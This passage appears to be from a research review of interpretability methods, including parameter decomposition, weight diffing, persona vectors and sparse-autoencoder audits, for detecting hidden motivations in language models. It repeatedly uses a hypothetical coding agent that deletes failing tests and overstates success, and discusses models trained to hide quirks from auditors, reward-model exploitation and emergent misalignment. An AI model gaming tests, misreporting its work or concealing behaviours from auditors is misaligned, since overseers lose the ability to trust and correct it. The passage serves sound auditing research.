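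Vigouroux and Sharkey also rewired the model by swapping the writing directions within two pairs of subcomponents. Each pair had one subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other tokens hardly changed. The decomposition had not been optimised for such swaps, so their success is better evidence that it found real mechanisms than accurate reconstruction would be. The researchers tried only these two pairs, so they did not select lucky cases from many failures.

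### Whether a set of inputs can specify a motivation

Anyone can recognise CSS by looking at it, but no single prompt displays a motivation, which is a pattern in how a model's actions would change if their consequences changed. A target set of failing tests would recover everything the agent needs for them, including Python syntax and file names, and any motivation would be mixed in with the rest.

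The choice of target set can also merge a motivation with something else. If two subcomponents of the same matrix are always active together in the target data, each at a constant strength, a single rank-one piece can write their combined output, so the decomposition need not keep them separate. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this with the numpy and pandas prompts, which use at least 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition but only 77 of the targeted one. If the agent deletes a test in every target prompt, one recovered piece might contain both the inclination to delete and the knowledge of how. Ablating that piece would remove an ability, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it isn't part of the motivation.

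The remedy is to include the controls in the target data, so that it contains both requested and unrequested deletions, and both honest and overstated reports. The target data then contrasts sets of inputs instead of covering a single topic. This makes the decomposition more likely to separate the motivation, but only from the things the researchers thought to vary.

The shortlisting method that worked for CSS might fail here. It keeps parts that are rarely active on ordinary text, which suits a narrow habit of cheating on tests. But a general tendency to seek apparent success might also affect the model's emails and essays, in which case the method would discard the parts behind it as general machinery.

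The decomposition can also miss redundant parts, because it puts whatever it classifies as unnecessary into the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for hidden duplicates by ablating each subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once in a model made only of the recovered parts. If the ablation does little in the full model but real damage in the reduced one, something in the catch-all was probably compensating. They trained a toy network to perform the same copying task in two separate layers, and the test showed that the decomposition had missed many of the duplicate parts. In the twelve-layer model, the test found no sign of hidden duplicates for numpy and pandas, but some preliminary signs for CSS. The test works only if the backup compensates almost completely, so a clean result doesn't rule out duplicates.

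### Grouping the survivors

A motivation is unlikely to fit into one rank-one piece of one matrix, so researchers have to group the surviving subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by description length, which is how they combined three angle-bracket subcomponents into one component.

Their algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks one of the few merges that lower the objective function most, with some randomness so that an early mistake doesn't determine the whole outcome. It continues until one group remains, and the researchers then go back to the point where further merging began to raise the objective function.

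How often two subcomponents must coincide depends on α, the weight the researchers put on the size of a group. For two subcomponents that the model needs equally often, merging lowers the cost if

α < (q / (1 − q)) · (log₂ k) / 2,

where k is the number of groups and q is the fraction of one subcomponent's uses that coincide with the other's. With 10,000 groups and α = 6.6, the two must coincide about half the time. With α = 60, they must coincide about 90% of the time. A motivation that the agent shares between coding and report-writing might therefore join its coding-specific partners at one setting and stand alone at another.

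The cost doesn't count links across token positions, so it could separate parts that belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The query and key parts of these heads might never be active at the same position. Researchers could look for such links in attribution graphs, which connect positions. Another option may be the approach of Cao and colleagues, who characterise each component by the activation features it reads and writes, and use those features to combine components into larger mechanisms.

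Another way to group subcomponents is by their effect on the output, rather than by how often they are active together. One such method, Fisher geometry, groups two subcomponents if small changes to them would shift the model's predictions in the same direction. This seems well suited to finding a motivation, whose parts should all favour the same outcome. Mayner predicted that Fisher geometry would work better than counting coactivations, and tested this in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment report without peer review.

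On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping parts by how strongly their importances coincided scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while Fisher geometry scored −0.01. Counting a part as needed whenever its importance exceeded 0.01, the default threshold used by Bushnaq and colleagues, scored 0.76, and a threshold of 0.1 scored 0.98. The toy networks probably favor grouping by coincidence, because each mechanism responds to its own input, so its pieces are needed together almost by design. In a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions where coincidence carried no information, Fisher geometry scored 0.36.

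Mayner also compared grouping methods on the small language model, where nobody knows the correct groups. Grouping by coincidence again did best at preserving the model's predictions with few groups. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", ablating the selected groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, and keeping only those groups closed 99.9% of the gap between the fully ablated model and the intact one. Ablating groups from a gradient-based method lowered the log-probability by only 1.7, and keeping only those groups closed about 0% of the gap.

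But the groups that did best were also the most disruptive. On the bracket prompts, ablating them raised the KL divergence on unrelated text by about 6 more than ablating the rival method's groups did. They may include components that the model needs for almost everything. A group that the model needs to delete a failing test is of little interest if the model needs it just as much to write a sentence.

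### Reading an ablation

In another invented example, one component remains after pruning and grouping, and the researchers ablate it in the intact agent. The agent's rate of unrequested deletion falls from 70% to 15%, and its rate of overstated reports falls from 50% to 12%. It still deletes obsolete tests on request, its repairs still succeed 60% of the time, and its estimate of the chance of a check doesn't change. The component would therefore meet the definition of a motivation-relevant component.

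Other results would suggest that the component does something other than motivate the deletions. If the agent also fails to delete tests when asked, the component contains an ability needed for deleting them. If the agent stops deleting tests because it no longer registers that nobody will look, telling it so again plainly might bring the deletions back, provided it can still take in that information another way. Repeating the information should not restore a missing motivation.

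### Rewriting a part by hand

Removing a part shows that a model depends on it. Changing what the part does, and predicting the result, is a harder test of whether researchers have understood it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. In the third layer's MLP, they found six subcomponents that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and not on colons in other contexts. They picked one and left its reading direction v alone, but replaced its writing direction u:

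u → −α·e,

where e is the direction that makes the token "o" more likely and α sets the strength. (The minus sign is there because the dot product of v with the activations is negative on emoticons.) The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". Goodfire stresses that the edit needed no training.

The team compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a trainable low-rank matrix to an existing weight matrix. It trained LoRAs on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples, to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and leave other predictions unchanged. It then measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on all text where the subcomponent wasn't important.

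| LoRA training set | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across all text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA better than the hand edit | Hand edit better than LoRA |
| 947 examples | LoRA better than the hand edit | LoRA better than the hand edit |

With enough examples, ordinary fine-tuning did better on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say the edit was the first technique they tried, and suspect that some of its side effects arise because the new direction also affects the fourth layer. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, and they call the example "cherry picked" for that reason. There may be no subcomponents devoted to a motivation.

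The comparison is still somewhat encouraging for work on motivations. Training the LoRA required labelled examples, which the team found by looking for tokens where the subcomponent was important. Labelled examples of apparent-success-seeking are hard to collect, because part of the behaviour is fooling whoever labels it. Bushnaq and colleagues think editing components is most promising in cases like this, where good training data are scarce or someone needs to understand what the edit does.

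### Fine-tuning in the component basis

A middle option between rewriting a subcomponent by hand and retraining a whole matrix is to train only the strengths of existing subcomponents. Each chosen subcomponent gets a multiplier that starts at 1, and training adjusts only these multipliers. This can amplify, suppress or reverse existing subcomponents but can't add new ones. In an exploratory hackathon project in 2026, one of VPD's developers used this method to destroy the small language model's ability to predict German while preserving its English.

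The first attempt adjusted 16 subcomponents. Most of their automatic labels mentioned foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone, so the researcher switched to the subcomponent with that label, a value subcomponent in the fourth layer's attention. Training its single multiplier raised the model's loss on German to about 10.8, the level of uniform guessing, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. This took about four tokens of German text, compared with 32 for LoRAs spread over the whole model. The researcher acknowledges that the comparison favours the single multiplier, because the decomposition and the labels had already used a good deal of German text.

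The side effects are more informative. By mistake, every method was trained to preserve only English. The LoRAs usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well as German, while the single multiplier barely affected French and Spanish. A LoRA confined to the same value matrix still damaged them, so the benefit came from choosing the right part of the matrix, not just the right matrix. Nobody has compared the multiplier with an edit based on a sparse autoencoder, which might have the same advantage.

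The model got worse at Italian even with the single multiplier. A closer look at the texts that activate the subcomponent suggested that it isn't purely German, so the edit had exposed an error in its label. A component labelled "seeks apparent success" might likewise contribute to the agent's tact or its habit of finishing tasks. Researchers would find this out only if they measured those behaviors too.

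The best multiplier for German was negative, so the edit reversed the component instead of removing it. That is acceptable when the aim is to destroy an ability. But reversing a motivation could produce an agent that tries to look unsuccessful, so researchers who want to remove the motivation would have to stop at a multiplier of zero.

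## Reading dispositions from what training changed in the weights

Suppose a coding agent tries to repair failing programs before a round of reinforcement learning and deletes the failing tests afterwards. A researcher who has both versions of the model can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_after − W_before.

Adding these differences to the earlier model gives the later one, so they must contain whatever made the agent start deleting tests. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones removes everything training left unchanged. If a stage of training creates a motivation, the weight difference is a natural place to look for it.

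The weight difference also contains everything else the training stage taught, such as better Python, and it may contain only part of the motivation. If the earlier model already had a circuit for pleasing its assessors, training might only have needed to strengthen it. The difference would then contain only the strengthening, and most of the circuit would remain in the earlier weights. An existing motivation that the stage did not change would not appear in the difference.

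### Singular value decomposition

The usual first step in examining a weight difference is singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of rank-one terms:

ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads a direction v and writes a direction u, both of length 1. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. The singular values σ are the strengths of the terms, ordered from largest to smallest.

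For example, fine-tuning might change the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) into one with rows (2.05, 0.04) and (0.04, 3.05). The difference has rows (0.05, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.05), and its singular value decomposition has two terms, with singular values 0.09 and 0.01. The first term has rows (0.045, 0.045) and (0.045, 0.045), and it reads and writes the direction (1, 1). The second has rows (0.005, −0.005) and (−0.005, 0.005), and it reads and writes (1, −1). Rank-one truncation keeps only the first term.

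The squared singular values are 0.0081 and 0.0001. Researchers call their sum the energy, and the first term holds about 99% of it. The stable rank is the energy divided by the largest squared value, here about 1.01. The ordinary rank is 2 because it counts every nonzero term, however weak. Stable rank is therefore the better guide to whether training concentrated its change in a few directions.

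The decomposition doesn't account for how the model uses each term. If training stored two behaviours in overlapping directions, the terms would mix them. A strong term might also have no effect on behaviour.

### Drawing out implanted quirks

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implanted behaviours in 56 language models to test methods for detecting those behaviours. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as sycophantic deference or secret geopolitical loyalties, and was then trained not to confess it. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from chat transcripts that demonstrate it.

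*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies rank-one truncation to these models. The researchers kept only the strongest term of each matrix's weight difference, added those terms to the original model, and asked the modified model 15 questions that invited a confession. Another language model read the answers and proposed ten possible quirks. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

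One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When asked about a quirk it would usually avoid mentioning, it said it sometimes hedged too much. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

The table gives the success rates, along with how often the models confessed before the training that taught them not to.

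| Source of the quirk | Success with rank-one truncation | Confessions before training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 85–98% | 59% |
| Chat transcripts | 18–38% | 10.5% |

In the model the researchers examined most closely, most weight differences had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They suspect that the strongest term holds the quirk and the weaker ones hold the training against confession, so truncation removes that training and leaves the quirk. They have not verified this, and they acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two behaviours so neatly.

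The last column suggests another reason for the gap between the two kinds of model. If truncation only undoes the training against confession, it can't make a model describe a quirk that it couldn't describe before. Unlike the transcripts, the synthetic documents state the quirk in words. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the document-trained models easier to audit in general. The high success rate may therefore partly reflect how well these models can describe themselves. Reinforcement learning includes no document describing the motivation it instils, so it is more like training on transcripts.

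Truncation also did poorly on quirks that depend on context. It worked well for deference to users and for emotional bonding, but badly for "reward wireheading", which sounds more like a motivation.

A preliminary test used a model that comes closer still, one trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. For instance, it might recommend "15.0 push-ups" because reward models supposedly give higher scores to numbers with decimal places. A single aim, getting high scores from reward models, could explain all 52 habits. The investigating model identified none of the biases with one term per matrix and three with either two or three terms. With three terms, it also raised the possibility that reward models were involved. The stable ranks were much higher than on AuditBench. The test was brief, but it suggests that one direction per matrix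 may not be enough to capture a disposition that is expressed in many ways.

Auditors may not need the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also introduces a method that amplifies differences between the next-token scores of a fine-tuned model and a reference model, and it performs as well as truncation. The method can help identify a quirk, but it doesn't locate the parts of the network behind the quirk.

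### Adding and comparing weight differences

Researchers can also add weight differences together, subtract them and compare their directions, which is known as weight arithmetic. One group used it to find directions in parameter space for traits such as sycophancy and "evil". They prompted a model to display a trait and then to display its opposite, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers without the prompts. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the direction for the trait is

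w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Much of what both copies learned, such as the format of the answers, cancels out in w. Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. On sycophancy tests unlike the training data, changing the weights this way changed the content of the model's answers more effectively than adding a direction to its activations did.

The researchers then used the "evil" direction to look for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that a model acquires through fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may express misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity when asked about unrelated subjects. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between its total weight change τ and the "evil" direction w:

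similarity = (τ · w) / (|τ|·|w|).

With a few exceptions, this number distinguished fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment from harmless fine-tuning, without requiring any examples of a model misbehaving. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* finds that different harmful datasets change the weights in relatively similar directions, which is likely why this worked.

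A single similarity score doesn't show what a model will do or which parts are responsible. The direction also comes from behaviour that people easily recognise as evil, and an agent that wants to appear successful might not behave that way. The researchers acknowledge that their method might detect only misalignment that humans can already detect. They also expect it to miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning while it runs. They suggest using parameter decomposition to read weight differences in finer detail.

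### Models that describe their own weight differences

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe weight changes in words. They began with 4,760 rank-one LoRAs, each of which makes a model refer to a particular topic when a prompt contains a secret code. For example, one LoRA makes the model compare language models to basketball stars when a question about language models starts with the right code. Otherwise, the model answers normally.

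The team then trained a second LoRA, called an adapter, on 4,660 of these changes. At each step, they applied one topic LoRA and the adapter to the model together, asked it "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the adapter to make the correct answer more likely. The same adapter had to work for every topic, so it could not memorise one answer.

On the remaining 100 LoRAs, a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the prompt, although it had been trained only on triggers that were codes. It also worked on LoRAs of higher rank. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the adapter still performed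 well on one model but did worse on another.

The team trained another adapter to report the headline behind a set of news stories on which a model had been fine-tuned. An adapter trained for one of the two tasks was essentially useless for the other, so neither had learned to interpret weight differences in general. Training an adapter to report motivations would probably require many models whose motivations are known. To produce those models, researchers would need a reliable way to instil a chosen motivation and confirm that the model had acquired it.

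### Emergent misalignment from a few directions

A very restricted change to the weights can produce emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) re-examines a set-up from earlier research in which fine-tuning trains a single rank-one LoRA. The change isn't necessarily weak, because the LoRA has a large scaling factor of 256. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that a LoRA in one layer was enough to make a 32-billion-parameter model give toxic or insecure answers. Adding a fixed direction derived from that LoRA to the original model's activations only partly reproduced the effect.

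One explanation is that a low-rank change has too little capacity to learn a new skill. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposes that it instead amplifies a malicious persona already present in the model, which would write insecure code. If so, misalignment should be most common at intermediate ranks, because the lowest ranks can't change much and the highest can learn the coding task directly.

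Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs of each. Misalignment peaked at around rank 50 and then fell, as predicted, but Cundy calls the results quite noisy. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at high ranks.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code. In a 32-billion-parameter model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after low-rank LoRA training and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They argue that the misalignment persona is a shortcut for fitting the data, and that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to fit the data without it. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, where the harm is explicit in the text, made more than 20% of answers misaligned. The results come from one family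 of models, and some come from a single run.

Rank-one experiments therefore show how small a weight change can evoke a disposition, but they don't measure how much ordinary training changes the weights. When all the weights could change, training on the insecure code mostly led to a different solution. A motivation that arises when a developer updates all of a model's weights might likewise change them differently from one that researchers have confined to a LoRA.

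### Reading a change with subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two ways of using parameter decomposition to interpret what training changes. One is to project the gradient from each training step onto the model's subcomponents. This is possible because the gradient and each subcomponent both assign a number to every weight, which makes them directions in parameter space. The projection would show how much a step strengthens, weakens or modifies existing subcomponents and how much it creates something new.

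A subcomponent with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2) reads the direction (1, 2) and writes the direction (3, 1). A training step could affect it in several ways.

| Change to the matrix | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rows (0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2) | Strengthens the subcomponent by 10% |
| Rows (−0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.6) | Makes the subcomponent write (2.9, 1.3) instead of (3, 1) |
| Rows (0.2, −0.1) and (0, 0) | Adds a part that reads (2, −1), a direction the subcomponent ignores |

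Suppose ablations had already linked a group of subcomponents to an agent's pursuit of apparent success. If training on programming tasks kept strengthening those subcomponents, researchers would have a warning before the agent deleted any tests. They could also find out which tasks were responsible.

Existing subcomponents may not account for much of a training step, though. The small language model has 9,972 subcomponents in use, but the attention and MLP matrices they come from hold about 28 million weights, so training can change those matrices in many more ways than strengthening or weakening subcomponents. A new motivation might be in the part of the change that existing subcomponents don't explain, which would have no labels.

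Single gradients can also be too noisy to interpret. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) argues that gradients reveal the directions of features better than the optimiser's weight updates do. But when a network was learning several tasks at once, the analysis had to pool gradients from many points in training. The paper leaves open whether its result extends to the training of large language models.

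A disposition can also grow when the gradient has no component in the expected direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies activation directions associated with a misaligned persona. Blocking these directions in the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow task. Removing them from the weight gradient instead, so the trained matrices could not learn to write along them, left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without any intervention. Training may have induced the persona indirectly, for example by writing a signal that later layers turned into those directions. Someone who watched only the gradient's projection onto a suspected subcomponent could miss this.

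*Gradient Atoms* (2026) applies a related idea without subcomponents. It computes a gradient for each document in a fine-tuning set and rescales the gradients so that a step of a given size matters about equally in any direction. It then splits them into sparse components, the best of which correspond to interpretable behaviours. These components show what the documents teach, but not whether training builds a new mechanism or reuses one the model already has.

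The other proposal from Bushnaq and colleagues is to apply VPD to the weight difference itself. One way to do so would be to leave the earlier weights intact and mask only the parts of the change:

W′ = W_before + Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Setting every mask to 1 gives the later model, and setting every mask to 0 gives the earlier one. VPD would look for parts of the weight change that the later model needs on only some inputs. Unlike the terms of a singular value decomposition, these parts would not have to be orthogonal, and VPD would split the change according to their effects on the output. A part needed for unrequested deletions but not for requested ones would be a candidate for a motivation.

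Removing such a part would only return the model to its earlier state. If the agent already wanted to appear successful before training, and training only strengthened that desire, the original desire would remain after the removal. Researchers would also have to decompose the earlier weights to find the rest of the mechanism.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have carried out either proposal on a trait or a motivation. Cao and colleagues describe a similar plan, called "parameter diffing", but leave it for future work. Their decomposition method already works on single matrices from a model with eight billion parameters. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an experiment that trained one subcomponent's multiplier on German, but it used the decomposition to limit what training could change, not to interpret a change.

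The closest trial is by bigsnarfdude, who applied singular value decomposition to the weight difference but ran VPD on the complete fine-tuned weights. In one early layer, the strongest writing direction of the change had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a direction the author had already associated with an authoritative style. In the other four layers listed, the similarity was at most 0.12 in absolute value. A later stage of training changed the weights 4 to 39 times as much on the author's measure, but the strongest directions of that change had similarities below 0.17.

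This is a promising sign that a weight difference can reveal which stage of training introduced a trait. But the post doesn't compare the result with directions for unrelated traits, so the match could reflect a dominant direction in the model's activations that is mostly unrelated to authority. The post also doesn't test whether removing the term changes the model's style.

### Whether a motivation would be as concentrated as a quirk

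*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* concludes that the behavioural changes caused by fine-tuning are geometrically concentrated. Its evidence comes from models that were each given a single quirk by training on uniform examples with a LoRA, which limits the rank of the change in advance. These conditions all favour concentration, and none of them would hold for a motivation that emerges from long reinforcement learning on varied tasks.

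*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) examines full fine-tuning, though not reinforcement learning. If rank is the number of singular values above 1% of the largest, the change to a weight matrix has 97% of the maximum possible rank. The difference between two random sets of starting weights, which is pure noise, has 99.6%, so fine-tuning looks almost random by this measure. However, the stable rank is 4.5 times lower for fine-tuning than for noise. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, 6.6 times as much as in noise, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 24. Most of the matrices in the AuditBench model have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The change from full fine-tuning is therefore clearly structured, but truncating it to rank one would discard nearly 96% of the energy.

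Energy doesn't measure importance for behaviour, so much of the discarded change might have little effect. But reinforcement learning also teaches skills, which could account for most of the strongest terms. A motivation that contributed only 1% of the energy might appear far down the list or be spread over many terms.

*ACLArena* (2026) provides some evidence from reinforcement learning. It trained an eight-billion-parameter model on four domains in succession and found that the weight changes from each domain were almost at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities between -0.004 and 0.004. If one general motivation made up most of what reinforcement learning changed, the four changes should have overlapped more. They could still share a small part, since a part that made up 6% of the length of every change would give a similarity of only 0.0036. The model might also have acquired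 a general motivation in the first domain and needed no further change to apply it in the others.

Work on reasoning models is more encouraging. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to approximate how fine-tuning for reasoning changes what a model's MLP layers compute. It finds this change far easier to decompose than the layers as a whole. Adding the approximation to the original model typically recovers 50–90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. So even a broad change in ability can have a fairly sparse description, but this doesn't show that one or two parts would contain a motivation.

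If training reuses an existing circuit, the weight change could be small and concentrated instead of diffuse. A rank-one LoRA that evokes a misaligned persona may work this way. The weight change would then be easy to find but would contain only the part that switches on the circuit.

A better test would be to train two copies of a model by reinforcement learning on the same programming tasks, letting only one of them delete the tests. Subtracting one copy's final weights from the other's would cancel some of the programming skill both learned, so whatever favours deletion would make up a larger share of the difference. Researchers could then measure how concentrated the difference is and check whether removing its strongest parts stops the deletions. They would also need a third copy, trained with the same tasks and permissions as one of the first two but in a different random order, because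 two runs can diverge considerably by chance.

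## What methods based on activations find about motivations

To find out whether a coding agent has begun to seek apparent success, researchers can run it on suitable prompts and look for a pattern in its activations that accompanies the behaviour. This doesn't require decomposing the model's weights, and it works on models a thousand times larger than the language model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Parameter decomposition therefore has to provide something that these patterns don't.

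A pattern in the activations may represent something, such as the topic of a text, without affecting what the model does. If adding the pattern to the activations changes the model's behavior, the pattern is a steering direction. To describe a mechanism, researchers would need to know which weights compute the pattern, what triggers it and which later parts of the network use it.

### Persona vectors

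A persona vector is a direction for a trait that someone has described in words, such as sycophancy. In the original method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers questions under an instruction to display the trait and again under an instruction to suppress it. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The vector at a given layer is

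v = h̄₊ − h̄₋,

where h̄₊ is the average residual-stream activation over the answers that display the trait and h̄₋ is the average over the others. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of a seven-billion-parameter model. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors could steer the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The chat model's later training therefore seems to have adjusted traits that the model could already represent. A motivation that emerges in reinforcement learning might likewise draw on representations formed much earlier in training.

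The low similarity also means that quite different vectors can steer the same trait, so a vector that steers a trait isn't necessarily the direction the model itself uses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) cites a mathematical proof of a similar limitation.

Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits in two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Nine of the traits, including "goal-oriented", "opportunistic" and "autonomous", concern how an agent works. Both models displayed all nine without steering, and adding the vectors raised the scores by an average of only 3.8 and 2.4 points out of 100. They conclude that these traits are part of how the models work by default, not separate directions that steering can amplify. However, a trait counted as a default only if it scored at least 70 without steering, which left little room for an increase.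 Subtracting the vectors would have been a better test of whether they control the traits, but the experiment only added them.

The 20-billion-parameter model refused to write "evil" answers, so the standard method produced no vector for that trait. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model still worked on the original. The standard method would have the same difficulty with a model that concealed a motivation, and an auditor can't count on having a fine-tuned variant to use instead.

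Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that can be used to steer it toward or away from a trait. They don't show what makes the model display that trait without being asked to. A researcher could instruct an agent to exaggerate its success and extract a vector from its activations as it answers, but exaggerating on instruction might not involve whatever makes the agent oversell its work unprompted.

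### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a direction without having to name the trait in advance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and many of the copies became broadly misaligned. For example, when a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

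The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units on the model's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and picked out the 1,000 units whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of these units and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" unit, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned copy than in any aligned one.

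The unit's activity had already risen substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning data was malicious, although the model still scored 0% on the tests for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the malicious share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The unit was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

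The unit represents a kind of character and is also a direction that can steer the model. It is less clearly a motivation, because steering with it produces a comically evil persona that recommends crimes rather than an agent that pursues a particular outcome. Wang and colleagues, like Cundy, suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens personas the model already has. They did not trace how the weights do this, and they say that explaining how the units interact with inputs and outputs may require circuit analysis. Tracing this matters because researchers can know a direction without knowing which weight changes produce it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, misalignment arose even when the trained matrices could not learn to write along such directions.

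Wang and colleagues also point out that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it reliably and could compare the model before and after a brief, narrow round of training.

### Audits of models with something to hide

In an auditing game, investigators examine a model without knowing what its trainers have hidden in it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, and three of four human teams detected it. Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator. The investigator questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and then gets ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The table gives average success rates across the main models, which have 70 billion parameters.

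| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus messages the model writes in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus the model's continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

The last three tools need no access to activations. Each uses an auxiliary model to generate a wide range of prompts, and without that model they did no better than conversation.

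Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest targets, the models that had learned their quirk from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on these models but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

A sparse autoencoder helped in one case, where a model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight when it could see which of the autoencoder's units were active. These included units for AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator found the bias in 15 runs when the model's answers had a forced opening.

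One failure is more relevant to the coding agent. One of the hidden behaviours was to write the expected test results into a program and present it as a complete solution. The autoencoder's active units included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a clue, but the investigators asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the behaviour. The unit represented the subject of the tasks but did not indicate what the model would do with them.

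None of the activation-based tools helped expose the models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some of these tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the favouritism. Truncating the weight difference did make one such model hint at its bias. This result only slightly favours weight-based methods, because having the models write messages in the user's role exposed the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

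### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some kinds of training leave marks even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The training had taught the models false facts, bad advice, a word game or a love of cats. For each one, the team computed

δ = h_after − h_before

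at the middle layer, averaged over 10,000 random web texts. They did this separately for each of the first five token positions. They then translated δ into the tokens it most resembled and also used it to steer the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

An AI investigator that had this information and could send five prompts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best investigator without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first investigator got the specific details mostly right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

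These traces are probably a by-product of narrow training. Every training example was about the same topic, so a model could reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. When the team removed the change along δ from the fine-tuned models, their predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigators could no longer reliably identify the training topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no trace.

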